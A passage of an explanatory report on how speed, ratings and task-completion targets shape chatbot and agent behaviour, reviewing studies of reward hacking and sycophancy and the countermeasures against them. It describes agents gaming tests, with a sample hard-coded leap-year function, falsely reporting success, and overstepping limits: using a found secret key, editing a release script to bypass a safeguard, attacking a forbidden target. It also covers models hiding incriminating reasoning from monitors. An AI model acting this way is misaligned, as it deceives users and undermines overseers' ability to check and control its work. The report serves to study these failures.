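According to The Decoder, WIRED reported a different reason. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. If so, one reason OpenAI withdrew a feature meant to give people better answers was that fewer people came back. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and OpenAI hasn't published daily usage figures with and without the router.

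Cost is another likely reason. Reasoning models use more computing power, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to check which model they had. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay enough to cover more of the expense, kept the router. That fits the cost explanation well, but it would also make sense if subscribers ask harder questions and mind waiting less.

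OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The router was unpopular at first, as Goldman (2025) reported within a week of the launch in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. However, the users who found GPT-5 cold were objecting to its tone rather than the wait.

These explanations are compatible, and nothing published shows how much each mattered. The appeal to choice is the least convincing, because a menu does little for people who don't use it, and reasoning models accounted for under 1% of free users' activity before the router arrived. When OpenAI gave free users a "Think" button in August 2026, another article in The Decoder doubted that such controls help, noting that users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher.

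Gizmodo and The Decoder also reported that the withdrawal removed a safety feature, since the router had sent conversations showing signs of distress to models better able to handle them. But OpenAI had written in its notes on 3 October 2025 that GPT-5 Instant had become as good as the reasoning model at such conversations, and that the router would send them to Instant from then on so that people got help sooner. If that assessment was right, faster help was an improvement, and the withdrawal in December took little protection away from free users.

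It is harder to tell how much accuracy they lost on other questions. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* cites launch reports that GPT-5 with web search was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error, and that with thinking switched on it made about 80% fewer errors than o3, an older reasoning model. These figures have different baselines, so they don't show how the fast and slow versions of GPT-5 compare. If GPT-4o and o3 both made errors in 10% of answers, the fast version would make them in 5.5% and the slow one in 2%. If o3's rate were 30% and GPT-4o's were still 10%, the slow version would be at 6%, slightly worse than the fast one.

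OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) has a similar problem, because it compares three models and doesn't show what any one of them gains from more time. It reports that, relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for paying customers.

### Turning down the effort

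A company can also keep the reasoning model and have it think for less time. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying that "users prefer faster responses". On 3 February it made another small cut to Standard. The January change had also shortened the "Extended" setting by accident, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for 25 days, until OpenAI fixed the mistake on 4 February.

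OpenAI says it adjusts these settings through experiments that look for the best balance between quality and speed. It doesn't say how it measured users' preference for faster answers or what happened to accuracy. That preference could mean that the extra thinking didn't improve the answers, or that people couldn't tell when it did.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, from high to medium. It did so because some users had waited so long in high mode that the program seemed to have frozen. Users then complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic later called the change a mistake.

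Programmers soon notice when code doesn't work, but Anthropic took more than a month to trace the complaints, partly because there were two other faults. LeadDev reports that a bug introduced on 26 March made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the points at which it runs a command or opens a file. The limit measurably reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Because the three faults overlapped, it's impossible to tell from the complaints how much harm the lower effort did by itself.

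Anthropic's Boris Cherny told Fortune (2026) that the company would test making high effort the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, accepting "additional tokens and latency". As with the router, the highest-paying customers would get slower answers first. Claude Code users could already change the effort setting, but people on the Pro plan of Cowork, a related product, could not.

### Penalising long reasoning

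Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. The simplest reward has two parts:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

Here λ is the penalty for each token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with λ set to 0.005, so the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. The table shows its results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column applies the formula to the averages.

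| Training steps | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The model's accuracy fell by a third while its reward rose by 42%. If λ had been 0.003, the original model would still have scored higher, 0.30 to 0.27.

This formula does the most harm on hard problems. On a harder version of the test, the original model used 97.3 tokens per problem and was right 15.3% of the time, for an average reward of −0.33, whereas an immediate guess would have scored about zero. Training then cut responses to 39.5 tokens, and accuracy fell to 8.1%.

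This was a very small model whose reasoning was already short, with little padding to remove, and the paper used the penalty as a baseline that its own method was meant to beat. But a larger model lost accuracy too. *Length Value Model* (2026) tested two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on *AIME 2025*, a demanding mathematics competition. The original solved 60% of the problems with an average of 6,595 tokens. A version trained with a length penalty solved 51.25% with an average of 5,599 tokens, 15% fewer.

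*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) helps explain the pattern. Early in training, shorter answers are more likely to be correct, so a length penalty mostly removes waste. This link weakens as training continues, and the penalty starts to remove useful steps. A larger penalty shortens answers faster but reduces accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The paper concludes that a length penalty "inevitably" reduces performance.

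Other results contradict that. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a penalty on length to cut the number of tokens by up to half on its training problems, with no loss of accuracy compared with the start of training. Smaller penalties saved fewer tokens but made the model more accurate than it was before training. Reinforcement learning without a penalty can also improve accuracy, so a model that finishes training with the same accuracy may have missed an improvement it would otherwise have made.

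*DLER* (2025) attributes earlier losses in accuracy to poor training methods. It used an even simpler penalty, cutting off any response that exceeds a length limit, and focused on the training algorithm. Training on a small dataset made responses 55% shorter but reduced accuracy on some tasks. Selectively merging the trained model's weights with the original's recovered the accuracy and still left responses 47% shorter.

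More selective penalties have worked even better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average and accuracy rose by 4.3%. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted training to the difficulty of each problem, pushing for brevity on easy ones and protecting accuracy on hard ones. They report responses up to 77% shorter, with better accuracy.

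So a model can respond faster without becoming less accurate, at least while it is still producing a lot of reasoning it doesn't need. But all these methods depend on knowing the correct answer during training, and nobody can check the advice given to the would-be baker that way. If a shorter chain of reasoning leaves out how long her savings would last, the reply may read just as well, and neither the user's rating nor the response time will show the omission.

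### Brief thinking and long answers

Optimising for speed pushes a chatbot towards shorter answers, while optimising for ratings pushes it towards longer ones because raters are biased towards length. If a company does both, the effects may partly cancel out. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies the same method to long reasoning and to the wordy answers that come from training on human preferences. On one reasoning benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4 to 57.1, with an average of 11,079 tokens. The new method reached 60.1 with an average of 7,923.

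The two pressures can act on different text, so they don't have to conflict. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so users mainly wait for the hidden reasoning that comes first. Cutting that reasoning makes the first words appear sooner, and the rest of a long answer can follow while the user reads. A company that tracked both the time to the first word and users' ratings could do well on both measures with a model that reasons briefly before writing a long answer.

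Shortening the visible answer carries its own risks. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-5.6 Sol update shows two replies to someone in San Francisco who wants to cycle to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model's reply is long, with bullet points on rain, wind and temperature. The new one is a few sentences long, and OpenAI says it "keeps only the details the rider needs". It clearly answers the question about rain better, but it leaves out the older reply's warning about high surf and rip currents, which would matter if the rider decided to swim.

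## Task completion as a target

An agent such as a coding assistant does a whole job, and the user may see only the result and a short report. Developers usually use an automated check to decide whether the job is finished. For code, the check is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected answer. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code.

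Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. An agent could write this:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

The function passes all three tests, but it gives the wrong answer for 2028 and any other leap year they don't cover. The task would still count as done in a completion rate.

Even an honest attempt can pass its tests and be of limited use. METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete automatically scored tasks that take people about an hour, yet AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in its randomised trial. METR suspected that the limited usefulness of some work that passes tests helped explain the discrepancy.

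When developers reward completion, an agent may game the check (a form of reward hacking), as the leap-year function does. It may also falsely report success, for example by claiming to have run tests it never ran. Or it may do more than the user asked in order to finish, such as using a password nobody offered it. An agent that oversteps may still produce correct work and describe it accurately, so neither the tests nor the report would reveal that it had overstepped.

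### Gaming the check

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it did so in every run. In another case, METR asked for a fast program, and o3 returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated.

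METR suggests that RE-Bench's rate was higher partly because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Both figures are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model read transcripts. When it compared these two methods on an older model, each missed cases the other found. People who attempted the same tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

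Misunderstanding what the user wants doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour. After o3 proposed gaming one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

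| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to game the check |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A single run changes the result by five percentage points here, so the differences could be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

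Passing an ordinary test doesn't show whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for existing coding problems so that no program can both match the written description and pass. If the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might expect it to report that 7 isn't prime. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different outputs for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if the tests are faulty, so an agent that passes has cheated.

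GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of one-off tasks and 54% of conflicting tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve fixing faults in large software projects. On short one-off problems, it cheated to pass only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests after being told not to, and others wrote code that recognised a test and handled it as a special case.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also count only successful cheating, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would look honest. That may be one reason more capable models tended to have higher rates.

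The instructions had a much larger effect than in METR's experiment. On short conflicting problems, the strict instruction to stop and explain reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The looser instructions also told the models not to modify the tests, but gave them no acceptable alternative to passing. Zhong and colleagues found more evidence that such an alternative reduces cheating when they let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

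Newer models still take shortcuts. Rogero describes a June 2026 analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### Siding with the grader

A model that games tests may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to help the user.

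In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy switched to the style its grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader's preferences.

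The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed much less between stages when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

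Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a job it could complete only with that tool.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader supposedly rewards completion | Promises broken if it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before this extra training, so the documents that praised completion changed little. But the rate fell to 9% when the model believed that the grader wanted honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected to be rewarded for it.

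The increase was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, and for some pairs of authorities it was uncertain or slightly negative. Later versions might also have shown an increase because they absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The released o3 had further training, so these figures don't describe it.

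Højmark and colleagues also compared two other models with versions of them that had learned to reward hack. On one choice of coding style, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to reward hack can therefore make a model more sensitive to graders in general, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between models.

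### Copying a teammate

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can copy each other's successful shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

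Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents may have copied the cheat because they took the record as permission, or simply because they learned from it how to cheat. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied a method that worked when honest code had failed.

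Approval could also lead agents to cheat without an example to follow. In one experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more, especially if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted.

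The effect varied by model and situation. One accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

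Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that code couldn't pass without cheating. The 94% figure therefore shows how agents respond to this setup, which may be rare for teams whose tests work properly.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Answering a question is a small task, so a test that marks every answer as right or wrong also measures task completion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring encourages models to state guesses as facts. It finds that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests coding agents.

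If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong or missing one scores 0, guessing never lowers the score. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by answering and nothing by expressing doubt. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 30% of those 40 right, and scores 72 despite giving 28 false answers.

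Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and telling the model what it is. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, each error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 30% confidence can expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing. On the 100 questions, the guesser would get 72 − 84 = −12 and the honest model would still get 60.

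| Confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The rule works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues show that a model makes errors even when its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. How answers are scored helps explain why later training doesn't teach the model to admit when it doesn't know.

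Kalai and colleagues support their argument with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but they didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it bluffed less. Still, the behaviour they describe persists. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### False reports of success

An agent with a broken tool faces a similar choice. If it admits that it couldn't do the job, the task counts as incomplete, while an invented result may pass. The simulated booking assistant had learned to exploit this by claiming false bookings. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with missing tools, incomplete inputs or files that they couldn't download. All of them hid failures from the user. They often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without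 saying so, and several created a file and presented it as the download.

Companies now test for this before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often a model's final message misrepresents its work on coding tasks, for example by claiming to have run checks that it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, did this four times as often as Astra. When a task needed web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the tests can be used to compare the models but not to estimate how often users receive false reports.

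Anthropic found an even larger difference between two of its models in tests in June 2026. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI also ran a simulation closer to ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new ending. Another AI system simulated the tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged minor problems, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success, in 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra, though not all of these were false reports.

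Serious cases are rarer. Rogero cites an analysis that looked for agents lying about success or weakening the review of their work, and found flagrant or highly consequential cases in nearly 2% of real coding sessions. False reports may be more common where users can't easily check the work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher complains that agents oversell their results, but adds that very difficult, hard-to-check tasks probably make such problems more frequent and more visible.

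### Doing more than the user asked

Completion rates don't normally measure how an agent completed the task. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to agents being too eager to finish and tending to treat anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed.

In the simulation, for example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret access key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an urgent change released from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked the release, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception. Both actions served the user's goal, but neither user had clearly agreed to them. The monitor flagged serious behaviour of this sort in 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%).

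Rates are much higher when a test puts an obstacle in the agent's way. OpenAI placed agents in simulated workplaces where they met a restriction, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the test left out safeguards that might have stopped the agent.

Telling agents when to ask for permission can reduce overstepping. On office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of relevant tests. With a policy on when to seek the user's approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

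Anthropic reported that Opus 5 sometimes tried to get round network restrictions or safety filters during internal use, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic gave the same upper limit for overstepping by Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Neither figure can be compared with OpenAI's, because the companies count different behaviour and a single task can involve many completions.

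Extra work can also be a nuisance without being a security risk. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which examined 20,574 real coding sessions, lists overstepping proper bounds as one of seven recurring problems. The study identified problems from developers' objections, so it would miss unrequested changes that nobody noticed.

### The measure, the check and the model's ability

Limited ability can't explain all of these failures. The model in METR's test recognised that its plan went against the user's intention, and in *ImpossibleBench* even a perfect programmer couldn't have passed honestly. But difficulty does create occasions to cheat. Rogero reports that models which behave well on standard tasks may start gaming harder versions. In Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

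It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three studies. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except among Claude models, while a third benchmark found that more capable models cheated less. Greater ability could reduce or increase cheating, since a stronger model has less need to cheat but is better at it.

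The evidence that weak checks contribute is stronger, because researchers have changed the checks without changing the model. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems, presumably because they could no longer learn from the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those problems, though they could still cheat by writing code to suit particular tests.

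Better tests don't remove the incentive to complete the task by any means, because a false report to the user or unauthorised use of an access key doesn't affect whether the code passes. Both the effect of Vaid's sentence about acceptance and o3's growing sensitivity to its grader suggest that the measure itself also matters. The o3 result is less direct evidence, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run, without a parallel run that used a different reward.

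Newer models often do better on tests of these problems, but progress has been uneven. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the models were told not to cheat, those rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Two months later, according to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

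OpenAI then built a test around very hard hacking exercises, with an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned exercise in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually accepted failure.

Better checks may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI says it changed its grading during reinforcement learning and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but it also changed Astra's training data. In an assessment of incidents during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic suggests that updated training environments have made its models' reasoning less biased, but warns that reducing reward hacking in training is becoming harder. Neither company has published a comparison that isolates the effect of better checks.

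Some of the improvement may also come from the limits of the tests. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Even without those runs, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

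## Countermeasures in training, product design and law

Better checks can make it harder for a coding agent to pass off unfinished work as finished, because someone can eventually run the code. A company can rarely check advice about a job or a marriage before training on it. Countermeasures for advice and companionship therefore need either a better training signal or limits on what a chatbot may do regardless of its scores.

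### Waiting for the outcome

A user might like a flattering reply at first and regret it later. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies send follow-up questions, days or weeks after a conversation, to users who have agreed to receive them. Users would report whether they had any regrets, had gained clarity or had made progress towards a goal. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after checking that they were valid measures.

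This would apply only in an opt-in mode for personal advice. The user would choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the chatbot pushed back, it would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it. It would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down or pointing them out.

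One of their examples is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one exchange at a time has no reason to mark it down. Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to build a longer-term signal:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Researchers would still have to show that those features lead to better outcomes.
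- A more costly option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. If a frank reply raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, it earns 0.2 at once. A technique called potential-based shaping adjusts the total at the end so that these early credits don't change which conversation scores best.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret, which means waiting for the outcomes.

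Anderson and colleagues report no trial of this proposal. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. This finding supports their complaint about current chatbots but doesn't show that the new mode would do better.

An opt-in mode also helps only those who choose it. Few free users picked ChatGPT's reasoning models from the menu, and people who want agreement have little reason to select a coach. Some people may still want one, since nearly half the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison chose a non-sycophantic chatbot.

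A company could add the roles to its menu without changing how it trains the model. Anderson and colleagues think this would be unstable, because the instructions for the coach would keep conflicting with the model's learned tendency to please users.

### Letting other people object

A chatbot that advises on a quarrel usually hears from only one side. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to consider the other people involved. Their method, PlurPO, needs no human ratings:

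1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's message and picks three people the advice could affect. For a researcher who wanted AI to write their conference reviews, it picked an author of the papers, the official overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
2. The model in training writes ten replies. It writes some of them from the point of view of the people affected, because a model that agrees by default would otherwise produce few critical replies to learn from.
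3. The frozen copy decides whether each reply endorses the user's action or pushes back. It then plays each affected person, and the user, and either accepts or vetoes the reply on that person's behalf.
4. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply r, training minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × (g_w − g_r)) − (α ÷ length of w) × log P(w)

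Here g is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's current probability to its probability before training, and P(w) is the model's current probability of writing w. The constants β and α set the strength of each part. The first part shrinks when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. That could happen while both become less likely, so the second part rewards raising the preferred reply's own probability.

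The researchers trained four small open models. These are the paper's headline results:

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Harmful intentions: rate of endorsement | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Disputes where a forum blamed the user: model cleared the user | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
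| The same dispute told by each side: model cleared both | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The first two rows count only replies that clearly endorsed or criticised the user. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, these made up 11.5% of general advice replies before training and 28.2% afterwards, so the first row leaves out most of its replies. In cases involving harmful intentions, clear replies rose from 15.7% to 85.5%, as the model had mostly been vague before training and then began to object.

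Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one version of a model to take no side, but this worked badly. The model told a user who had cheated on his girlfriend, "Your feelings are valid". Cheng and colleagues had already found that people often take neutral replies as approval.

PlurPO takes a lot of computing, because every training message requires many replies and judgements. This work need not be repeated for every model, since data built with an 8-billion-parameter model also made a 32-billion-parameter one less sycophantic. A more serious problem is that the trained model more often criticised users unfairly, blaming those whom the forum had cleared. The veto may contribute to this, because it lets the other party block support that the user deserves. For example, when someone is leaving a controlling partner, the advice also affects the partner, who could therefore veto it.

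The method suits conflicts better than decisions that mainly affect the user, such as the baker's, where there may be nobody to object. It also hasn't been tested against a competing reward for approval, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that such a reward could undo some of the gain. The tests compared models' replies with crowd verdicts, mostly using AI judges, so they don't show whether people repaired more friendships.

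### Blocking a launch

A less sycophantic model can still lose to a more flattering one in the final A/B test. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI changed its rules for approving releases. Until then, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for false statements and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, publish known limitations with each update and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

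These measures apply at the stage where the flattering version was chosen, and they take staff time and cause some delay. The volunteers may be less useful than they seem, because people who sign up to test software probably differ from the isolated or distressed users most at risk.

Later releases provide only indirect evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise. The company has repeatedly reduced flattery and teasers, but often after a model was already in use. For example, it released GPT-5.3 Instant with teaser-style endings and weaker results than its predecessor's in some safety tests. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never said how bad a result would have to be to block a launch. Release notes list only what the company released, so they wouldn't show a blocked launch.

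Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests that policymakers could ask companies whether they have run A/B tests comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic behaviour, and what happened to retention. They could also ask who approves releases, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages per user.

### Written rules for behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, discourages sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which tells the model to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with engagement more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Anthropic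 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may benefit from having other support too.

OpenAI's rule is easier to test because a reviewer can look for replies that discourage contact with friends. Anthropic's rule covers more situations but requires the model to predict what a user would want on reflection, often from only a few messages.

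Both companies' models passed Isley and colleagues' test of deference, but this is only a partial check because the test didn't cover dependence or attempts to prolong a conversation. The GPT-4o update also showed that good rules are not enough if they apply only to the model and not to the managers who decide on a launch.

### Break reminders and friction

OpenAI introduced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, in the same statement in which it rejected time spent as a goal. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reminder could help by interrupting the impulsive self and letting the considered self decide whether to go on. In the earlier example, if reminders reduced moreishness from 0.75 to 0.5, the average visit would shrink from five items to three and the user's net benefit would rise from 1 to 3.

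Break reminders can work only if people stop to think instead of dismissing them. OpenAI cited the reminders in its defence when eight states sued it in October 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), but the company's statement included no evidence that they work. The reminders also don't change the chatbot's replies, so its next message could still tempt the user to stay.

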